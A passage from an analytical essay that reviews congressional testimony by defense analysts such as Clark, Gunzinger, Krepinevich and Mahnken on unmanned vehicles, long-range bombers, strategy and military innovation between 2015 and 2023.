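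Clark and Connor agreed, though, that the Navy should cancel more projects. Connor thought that if projects were bold enough, perhaps half would fail. Both criticized the Navy's minehunting package for its Littoral Combat Ship. Clark said the test plan did not let managers replace a poor unmanned vehicle with a better one. Connor wrote that the Navy was reluctant to drop a program it had spent so much on, partly because it would have to report a "failure" to Congress.

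Clark wanted the Navy to move more research projects into regular purchasing, but he also thought DARPA was under too much pressure to do the same, which made it cautious. He tried to reconcile these views by assigning near-term improvements to the services' laboratories and risky ideas to DARPA. That division of labor makes sense, but somebody still has to pay to turn DARPA's successes into equipment, so it leaves open the gap between research and purchasing that Clark first complained about.

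### Large unmanned vehicles and the Orca

In 2017 Clark returned to the House subcommittee to present CSBA's design for a future fleet, alongside rival studies by a Navy team and the nonprofit research organization MITRE. Representative Joe Courtney asked what the Navy should buy first. According to CSBA's *Panel*, Clark chose extra-large undersea vehicles and two kinds of unmanned surface vessel, one of them based on DARPA's Sea Hunter. They would carry sensors, jammers and decoys to interfere with the enemy's surveillance and command networks, so that other forces could survive in dangerous waters.

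For these missions, the vehicles did not need to decide whether to kill anyone. They also did not need the precise target information that Clark had said undersea vehicles lacked.

The Navy ordered five extra-large undersea vehicles, called Orca, from Boeing in 2019. Boeing had unveiled the prototype behind the design in 2016, before Clark spoke, so the purchase is not evidence that the Navy was following his advice. Congressional auditors found in 2022 that the program was at least three years late and 64 percent over its original cost estimate. The Navy received the first test vehicle in December 2023.

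Clark had also argued that payloads such as unmanned vehicles needed less elaborate requirements than ships, and that the Pentagon should rely more on prototypes. The Navy treated Orca as a quick prototype effort to meet an urgent need, but this lighter process did not deliver the vehicle quickly. The auditors faulted the Navy for not first making Boeing show that it was ready to build Orca. Extra-large vehicles may still prove useful.

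The Navy designed a smaller vehicle, Snakehead, for launch from submarines. In its budget request for 2023, it proposed ending the program, partly because too few submarines could host the vehicle. Clark had raised this problem in 2015, when he said that submarines needed more payload space and better equipment for launching and recovering vehicles.

### Gunzinger's case for a large bomber force

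Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, testified to the same House subcommittee on September 9, 2015. In *The Future of Air Force Long-Range Strike* (Gunzinger, 2015), he described two contests that he thought should determine what the Air Force bought.

One competition was between aircraft trying to hide and defenses trying to find them. The B-52 was designed to fly high, but Soviet missiles became able to reach it there. Bombers then flew low, where the ground hid them from radar, until the Soviet Union developed fighters that could detect and attack targets below them. The United States responded with the stealthy B-2, but after the Cold War it bought only 21 instead of the planned 132. By 2015 the Air Force had 159 bombers, and only the B-2s could get through modern air defenses.

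The other contest was between forces firing large numbers of guided weapons at each other. American aircraft could make fewer flights from bases beyond the reach of most enemy missiles. Each B-52 averaged 0.6 flights a day in the 1991 Gulf War, mainly because the bombers' bases were distant. At that rate, the 19 B-2s available for missions would make about 11 flights a day, which fits Gunzinger's estimate of 10 to 12. A fighter has about one-fifth of a bomber's range without refueling and one-tenth of its payload. Gunzinger concluded that the Pentagon should reverse its priorities and use bombers for most long-range attacks, with fighters protecting them.

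Gunzinger also warned that cutting the order for a new bomber would raise the price of each aircraft, because fewer aircraft would share the development costs. In his examples, each aircraft cost $1.6 billion to $2 billion in an order of only 20, and at least 70 percent less in an order of 100. The larger order could still cost more in total, as much as $60 billion compared with $40 billion at the top of his range, so it is good value only if the Air Force needs the extra bombers.

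Flightglobal's *Experts* (2015) reported that Gunzinger and another witness agreed with Robert Elder, a retired general who had commanded the bomber force, that the planned 80 to 100 new bombers were too few.

Gunzinger's written statement did not mention unmanned or optionally crewed aircraft, which is surprising because five years earlier he had recommended up to 100 bombers able to fly with or without a crew. In *Sustaining America's Strategic Advantage in Long-Range Strike*, Gunzinger (2010) compared the choices at length and found that removing the crew from a large bomber brought little benefit. A cockpit for two might weigh 6,000 pounds, about 4 percent of the empty weight of an aircraft the size of a B-2. The cost of large aircraft rises roughly with weight, so removing the cockpit would save a similarly small share of the cost. It would not make the bomber much stealthier either,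 because the bomber's shape depends mainly on the weapons it carries.

Unmanned aircraft can fly for longer than any crew could stay alert, but Gunzinger thought this had a drawback too, because a failure becomes more likely the longer an aircraft stays up. He estimated that for the same 80 percent chance of success, the critical systems on a 50-hour mission would need to last 250 percent longer between failures than on an 18-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, the difference in flying time alone implies an increase of about 180 percent. Either increase would require more backup systems, which would add weight and cost.

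His strongest argument for a crew was that communications with an unmanned bomber could be lost, a danger Representative Coffman also raised in 2014. Without a communications link or full autonomy, the bomber would be little more than a reusable cruise missile, unable to find a target that had moved or reliably recognize a decoy. In 2010 he thought the AI needed for full autonomy was well beyond what was possible. He also doubted that an unmanned bomber could meet the rules for carrying nuclear weapons. Commanders could still fly the bomber without a crew on very long or dangerous missions.

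Gunzinger and Clark proposed different solutions to unreliable communication. Gunzinger wanted to keep people aboard because a large bomber could carry them at little extra cost. Clark described vehicles too small to carry people.

Gunzinger was more willing to make other aircraft unmanned. In 2010 he recommended an unmanned strike aircraft for carriers that could reach targets 1,500 nautical miles away. He also wanted unmanned aircraft to jam enemy defenses from inside defended airspace, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sooner, Not Later*. Elder was warier about bombers. According to the magazine, he had earlier told a congressional caucus that the country might accept an unmanned bomber around the time people accepted airliners without pilots.

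By the time of Gunzinger's 2015 statement, the Pentagon had already asked for a bomber that could fly with or without a crew, and he dealt mainly with how many to buy and how to control the cost. His silence on the subject therefore does not show that he had changed his mind.

The Air Force chose Northrop Grumman to build the bomber, now called the B-21, seven weeks after he testified, much too soon for his testimony to have shaped the design. The Air Force planned to buy at least 100, and the first one flew, with a crew, in November 2023. In 2025 Congress added $4.5 billion to expand production. In 2016 the Navy gave up its plan for an unmanned carrier aircraft for surveillance and strike, and decided instead to build an unmanned tanker, the MQ-25, to refuel its crewed fighters.

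## Krepinevich and Mahnken on strategy and the pace of military innovation

On October 29, 2015, two days after Clark's hearing on undersea warfare, Krepinevich argued to the Senate Armed Services Committee that nobody could properly say which vehicles and aircraft to buy until the government had decided how it meant to deter or fight China. Clark and Gunzinger both made recommendations to Congress about these purchases that autumn.

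### Strategy before forces

In the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript *Alternative Approaches to Defense Strategy and Force Structure* (2016), Krepinevich began with the threats from China, Russia and Iran. He called them "revisionist" powers, meaning states that want to overturn the existing order in their regions. He thought they posed a far larger problem than the minor powers and militant groups the Pentagon had planned for since the Cold War. He said the form of the threat was changing too. China was preparing to attack the satellites and networks that US forces depend on, and all three countries used proxies, paramilitary forces or soldiers in disguise to gain ground without open war.

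Krepinevich said American means were shrinking at the same time. He expected defense spending to fall from over 4 percent of national output in 2010 to less than 3 percent by 2020. This was weak evidence, because the share can fall when the economy grows, and it stayed above 3 percent. John McCain, the committee's chairman, noted that spending after inflation was almost the same as thirty years earlier, though the money now bought 53 percent fewer ships. Krepinevich was more persuasive on personnel. The cost of each service member had risen by over 50 percent after inflation since 2001, which left less for training and equipment.

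He also argued that American bases and ships were losing value because China was increasingly able to hit them, even though the bases and ships themselves had not changed. Allies once reassured by a big American base might start to worry about it.

Krepinevich concluded that the United States could no longer rely on a "rich man's strategy" of outspending its rivals. It had to decide what it wanted to achieve, then how to achieve it with limited means, and only then which forces to buy.

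His example was the defense of Western Europe in the 1980s. The Army and Air Force had an operational concept, AirLand Battle, for holding off the first wave of a Soviet attack while striking the second wave behind it. The concept let planners work out what they needed. For instance, they stored equipment in West Germany so that troops could fly in quickly and collect it. The Navy planned to keep Soviet forces north of a line from Greenland to Britain, and the Marines stored equipment in Norway.

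Krepinevich saw nothing comparable for the western Pacific. The United States could defend the "first island chain", which runs from Japan through Taiwan and the Philippines. It could instead back a small force there with the threat of nuclear war, give up territory and build up for a counter-offensive, or blockade China from a distance. These options require different forces in different places. He did not recommend one to the committee, though he had argued for defending the islands in a magazine article that spring.

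Neither his spoken nor his written statement mentioned robots, unmanned vehicles or autonomy. The omission fits his argument, since he thought it was too early to say which machines to buy. He discussed technology mostly as the reason older forces were becoming less useful, and his example of using it well was the offset strategy of the 1970s.

But strategy cannot always come first. Krepinevich conceded in a footnote that the choice of strategy depends partly on the operational concepts available, which in turn depend on equipment and bases. If an unmanned vehicle can watch a strait for six months, for example, defending the islands becomes more practical. Congress also has to fund the military every year, whether or not the Pentagon has a strategy.

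Another witness, Dakota Wood of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, doubted that strategy much affected how large a force the country needed. He found that the United States had used roughly the same size of force in each major war since Korea, despite large changes in technology and strategy. He therefore recommended fixed targets, such as 50 active Army brigades and about 350 ships. Wood wanted the Pentagon to keep exploring unmanned systems but thought the size of the force mattered more. The wars he cited are a doubtful guide to a war with China, because none of those earlier enemies could destroy distant American bases with accurate missiles.

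### Preble's case for doing less

Christopher Preble of the Cato Institute agreed that strategy should come first but disagreed about its objective. Krepinevich had assumed that the United States would keep preventing any hostile power from dominating East Asia. Preble called this approach "primacy" and said it meant keeping forces abroad to stop threats before they grew. In his view, it encouraged rich allies to neglect their own defenses while American taxpayers and troops carried the burden.

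Preble wanted allies to deal with threats in their own regions first. The Navy would mostly stay closer to home and deploy if the allies failed. The Army would rely more on reservists, and submarines would carry the entire nuclear force. Preble argued that when commitments exceed means, a government can either raise its budget or cut its commitments. He warned against cutting forces before cutting their missions, which would leave a smaller military trying to do the same work.

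Krepinevich's own figures show why the two men could disagree. French defense spending had fallen from an average of 2.9 percent of national output in the late 1990s to 1.9 percent in 2013, and German and British spending had fallen too. Preble would blame American protection. That protection lasted throughout the period, so it cannot by itself explain the fall, but it may explain why allies felt safe enough to make cuts. European governments have spent much more on defense since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the increase does not settle the argument because they were responding both to Russia and to doubts about American help.

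In East Asia, Preble's proposal depends on whether Japan, Taiwan and others could build up their defenses before China took advantage of an American withdrawal. He proposed renegotiating or ending security commitments over about a decade, which would give allies some time. Krepinevich would probably consider that decade the most dangerous part of the plan.

### Mahnken's imagined war over Taiwan

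Mahnken (2017) shared Krepinevich's view of the threat. In *Recommendations for a Future National Defense Strategy*, he told the Senate committee on November 30, 2017, that preparing for competition and war with great powers should have the highest priority. He asked for new operational concepts but did not mention autonomy or unmanned systems. He also wanted the military to be able to deter or fight a regional enemy such as North Korea at the same time, while waging a worldwide campaign against jihadist groups. He ranked these tasks but did not propose dropping any.

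Two months later, on January 30, 2018, he testified to the House Armed Services Committee while serving on the 2018 commission. According to the committee's *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare* (2018), he set aside his written text and asked members to imagine a war over Taiwan.

In the scenario, China opens with precise missile attacks on Taiwan's military facilities and on US bases, perhaps including those in Japan and Guam. Chinese submarines armed with cruise missiles may be waiting off Norfolk and San Diego, so the United States has to decide how much of its force to keep at home. China also moves its mobile nuclear missiles out of their garrisons and sends its missile submarines to sea, which could make Washington hesitate. It then attacks satellites and supply networks, sometimes in ways that are hard to trace. Beijing blames Taiwan for the war, threatens American companies'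 investments, and warns that it cannot guarantee the safety of Americans in China.

Mahnken then described a scenario in which Taiwan holds out with American help, but China prepares for a long war instead of making peace. He asked how ready the United States and its allies were for that.

He drew five needs from the scenario:

- forces with enough depth to fight, take losses and recover
- an industry that can support a long war
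- a supply system that works under attack
- better defenses for the United States itself, including its networks, bases and satellites
- ways to identify and counter foreign efforts to influence American and allied societies

The industrial need is the least obvious of these, and it follows from the assumption that Taiwan survives. American factories would hardly matter if China won in a week, but in a war of many months each side would have to replace the ships, aircraft and missiles it had lost. Mahnken said the Pentagon had spent two decades asking its suppliers for efficiency. An efficient factory has little spare capacity, so it cannot suddenly produce much more.

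Mahnken thought such a war unlikely and gave no estimate of losses. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, the second witness, described a simulation by his colleagues in which Chinese missiles destroyed more than 200 aircraft on the ground and hit almost every US ship in port in Japan. James Thomas, the third witness, who had left CSBA by then, wrote that US forces used an average of 750 guided weapons a day in the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq war, and that against a great power they might run out of the preferred types within days.

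Mahnken did not argue for cheap unmanned vehicles in his spoken or written statement, though the need for a force that can absorb losses seems a natural argument for them. He addressed new technology only when members asked. Representative Elise Stefanik suggested a list of fields for more investment, including AI, robotics, quantum technology and synthetic biology. Mahnken called it the right list and said the United States might be falling behind in AI, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons. He favored more money across these fields because nobody could predict which would produce results. That is reasonable for early research, but it is close to the unfocused spending that Clark had criticized. Thomas thought the country could no longer afford to lead in everything, and Scharre would have put information technology first.

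The Navy was retiring the X-47B, an experimental unmanned jet that had flown from aircraft carriers. Thomas suggested using it instead to train crews for the MQ-25 tanker. Mahnken agreed, and said that retiring and perhaps dismantling an aircraft the taxpayer had already paid for "makes no sense".

### Scharre's objections on money and speed

Scharre's opening list of needs included stealthy unmanned aircraft, which he called uninhabited. They would stay inside defended areas for long periods and hunt mobile targets such as missile launchers. A mobile launcher can leave before a distant aircraft or missile arrives, so it helps to have an aircraft already overhead. Later in the hearing, Scharre said these aircraft could find targets for the new B-21 bomber and make some attacks themselves. Small drones launched from the air could jam radars or act as decoys. Mahnken agreed with the others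 about the bomber and said it would need "adjuncts" as well as a longer production run.

The two men differed more about why the military had not adapted. Mahnken stressed unstable and inadequate funding. Scharre agreed that budgets should be stable but thought the Pentagon already had enough money if it spent that money better. From 2001 to 2008, the regular budgets of the Navy and Air Force grew by 22 and 27 percent after inflation, yet the numbers of combat ships and combat aircraft fell by 10 and 20 percent. Scharre blamed slow purchasing, the difficulty of canceling old programs, and resistance within the services to new ways of fighting, especially with robots.

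His example of slow purchasing was the heavily armored truck that troops in Iraq requested for protection against roadside bombs. The request sat in the Pentagon for two years before Defense Secretary Robert Gates stepped in. The technology was not especially new, so research spending would not have solved the problem.

When Representative Anthony Brown asked what the Pentagon could cut, Mahnken suggested surplus bases. He said earlier budgets had removed most of the weapons programs that deserved to be cut, and perhaps some that did not. Thomas and Scharre wanted to move money from short-range aircraft to long-range ones, and Thomas also wanted to shift the balance from crewed to unmanned systems. The choice Thomas and Scharre offered Congress was clearer but politically harder, because short-range fighters have many supporters in the Air Force and Congress.

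### Mahnken's turn to autonomous systems

Two years later, on February 11, 2020, Mahnken (2020) called for more investment in AI, autonomous systems and hypersonic weapons in his prepared statement to the House committee, *The Department of Defense's Role in Long-Term Major State Competition*. He also supported Mosaic Warfare, a program run by DARPA, a past client of CSBA. The program aims to replace some large, expensive platforms with many cheap units that commanders can combine in different ways to decide and act faster than the enemy.

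Mahnken's most developed proposal for unmanned systems was for the United States and its allies to link their existing Reaper and Global Hawk surveillance drones into a network and immediately share what the drones saw. This would make it harder for China or Russia to use force secretly and give the allies evidence on which to act together. He thought it would cost much less than sending fighters or warships to meet each Chinese provocation.

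The idea suits peacetime better than war. Both aircraft are large, lack stealth and depend on communication links. Iran shot down a Navy drone of the Global Hawk family in June 2019, and China's air defenses are stronger than Iran's. The network might not last long once fighting began, but an attack on the drones would at least be public, which may be enough for deterrence. The proposal needs little autonomy, because people on the ground control the aircraft and interpret the sensor data.

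Mahnken also proposed placing mobile missile launchers on American and allied territory in the region to threaten Chinese ships and aircraft, and giving bases stronger shelters and better defenses, possibly including lasers on unmanned aircraft. He insisted that experiments with such ideas should change what the Pentagon buys. He wrote that experiments had too often been side projects that only gave the appearance of innovation.

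He wanted the Pentagon to accept more risk in long-term programs to achieve large advances in technology, as did the 2018 commission. Scharre had advised nearly the opposite. He thought the Pentagon should start buying a major weapon only when its technology was mature, because otherwise it would wait many years for something that might no longer suit the threat. He wanted research and experiments to continue separately.

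Scharre's advice seems better for drones and software, which change quickly and the military can replace often. Mahnken's makes more sense for a submarine or bomber that will serve for decades, because a cautious design may be out of date for most of its life. Mahnken did not say which programs should take the extra risk, what the autonomous systems should do, or which decisions should stay with people.

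### What Krepinevich took from earlier innovations

Krepinevich returned to the subject on December 6, 2023, before a House subcommittee on technology and innovation. By then he was at Hudson and the Center for a New American Security, and Gunzinger was at the Mitchell Institute. In the hearing transcript, *Back to the Future* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024), Krepinevich described four militaries that had changed how they fought before their rivals did: the British navy before the First World War, the German army and American navy between the world wars, and the US Air Force between Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War.

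He explained the German case most fully. After their defeat in 1918, the Germans spent several years studying what had gone wrong. In trench warfare, an attacker who broke through one line usually found that the defenders had formed another behind it. The Germans decided to push so far and so fast into the enemy's rear that no new line could form.

That concept determined what kind of tank they needed. They chose range and speed over thicker armor and stronger guns. An army that expected to fight slowly along a fixed front would sensibly have chosen armor and firepower instead.

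Civilian industry led the development of aircraft, motor vehicles and radio between the wars, so the underlying technology was not secret and other countries had it too. France used it mainly to improve the way it already fought. In the United States, cavalry officers still argued for horses, and in some exercises they moved the horses by truck.

In the fall of 1937, the Germans put a complete armored division into a field exercise for the first time. Its performance astonished observers. Krepinevich said that no study or wargame could have had the same effect. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, although only ten of its divisions were armored.

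The case supports his view that a military should decide how it will fight before it settles on a machine's design. It gives weaker support to his larger claim that successful innovators share certain traits, including a clear vision, a defined military problem, realistic exercises, leaders who stay in post for many years, and the ability to adapt quickly. The four cases he chose were all successes, and he mentioned failures only in passing. To show that these traits matter, he would also need to show that militaries that failed to innovate mostly lacked them. Germany also lost the war, and Arthur Herman, a historian at Hudson who testified beside Krepinevich, recommended a book on how the German economy limited what its army could do.

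Krepinevich thought a country could sometimes let a rival move first. In the nineteenth century, Britain let France begin building steam-powered and ironclad warships, saw what worked, and then built more of them faster. This saved Britain from making its own wooden fleet obsolete too early. The approach depends on having the stronger industry, so the United States would struggle to copy it in shipbuilding, where it has lost most of its capacity. Herman warned that China was now using the same approach with American inventions.

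He advised building a training center, perhaps in Australia, where American and allied troops could practice defending islands against a force that fights like China's. He also wanted the leaders of major changes to serve for up to ten years in related posts, instead of leaving after two or three. Both proposals are cheap compared with a new weapon, and exercises at the center could show which unmanned systems are useful before Congress pays for thousands of them.

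### Advice on AI and unmanned aircraft in 2023

Krepinevich's clearest argument for AI was about human limits. The crew of an air defense battery or a carrier group may face a stream of missiles for ten or twenty minutes and have to decide which to shoot at first. He said a person's mind "starts to go to Jell-O". Pilots have the same trouble after about eight hours of flying, and he suggested that a drone using AI might be the answer in such cases.

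The argument is strong for missile defense because the decisions are fast and repetitive, and the targets are usually machines. But mistakes can still kill people. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot batteries shot down a British and a US Navy aircraft. Krepinevich did not say how closely people should supervise such a system. He also warned that AI could help small groups write malicious software, and that cheap precision guidance would make militant groups' rockets far more dangerous.

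Gunzinger (2023) said more about unmanned aircraft than he had in 2015. In his written statement, he urged the Air Force to buy its planned unmanned jets, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and to find new uses for them. He feared the service would treat them only as substitutes for the fighters it lacked. The military had made a similar mistake with the Predator, which it first used only for surveillance and armed later.

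He proposed using the unmanned jets to disrupt China's air and missile defenses so that other aircraft could follow. Wargames at his institute suggested this could work, but he gave no figures for how many jets it would take or how many would be lost. He mentioned AI only briefly, as one of several technologies the Pentagon should use.

He also insisted that the Pentagon buy new technology in large numbers. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, 20 stealth aircraft with guided bombs struck 28 targets, while it took 41 older aircraft with unguided bombs to strike one. Many officials took such results as a reason to cut the fleet. Gunzinger replied that an aircraft can be in only one place at a time. By his rule of thumb, only a third of a deployed force is on a mission at any moment, so of about 100 combat-ready F-22 fighters, some 30 would be in the air across the whole western Pacific.

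He told the subcommittee that buying aircraft in large numbers would also help innovation, because private investors will pay to develop an aircraft only if they expect the Pentagon to buy it. The prospect of orders was already drawing venture capital to the unmanned jets.

Gunzinger did not say how much autonomy the jets should have. Jets sent ahead against China's air defenses could lose their communications, a danger he had raised about unmanned bombers in 2010. Their value in the role he proposed therefore depends heavily on what their software can do on its own.
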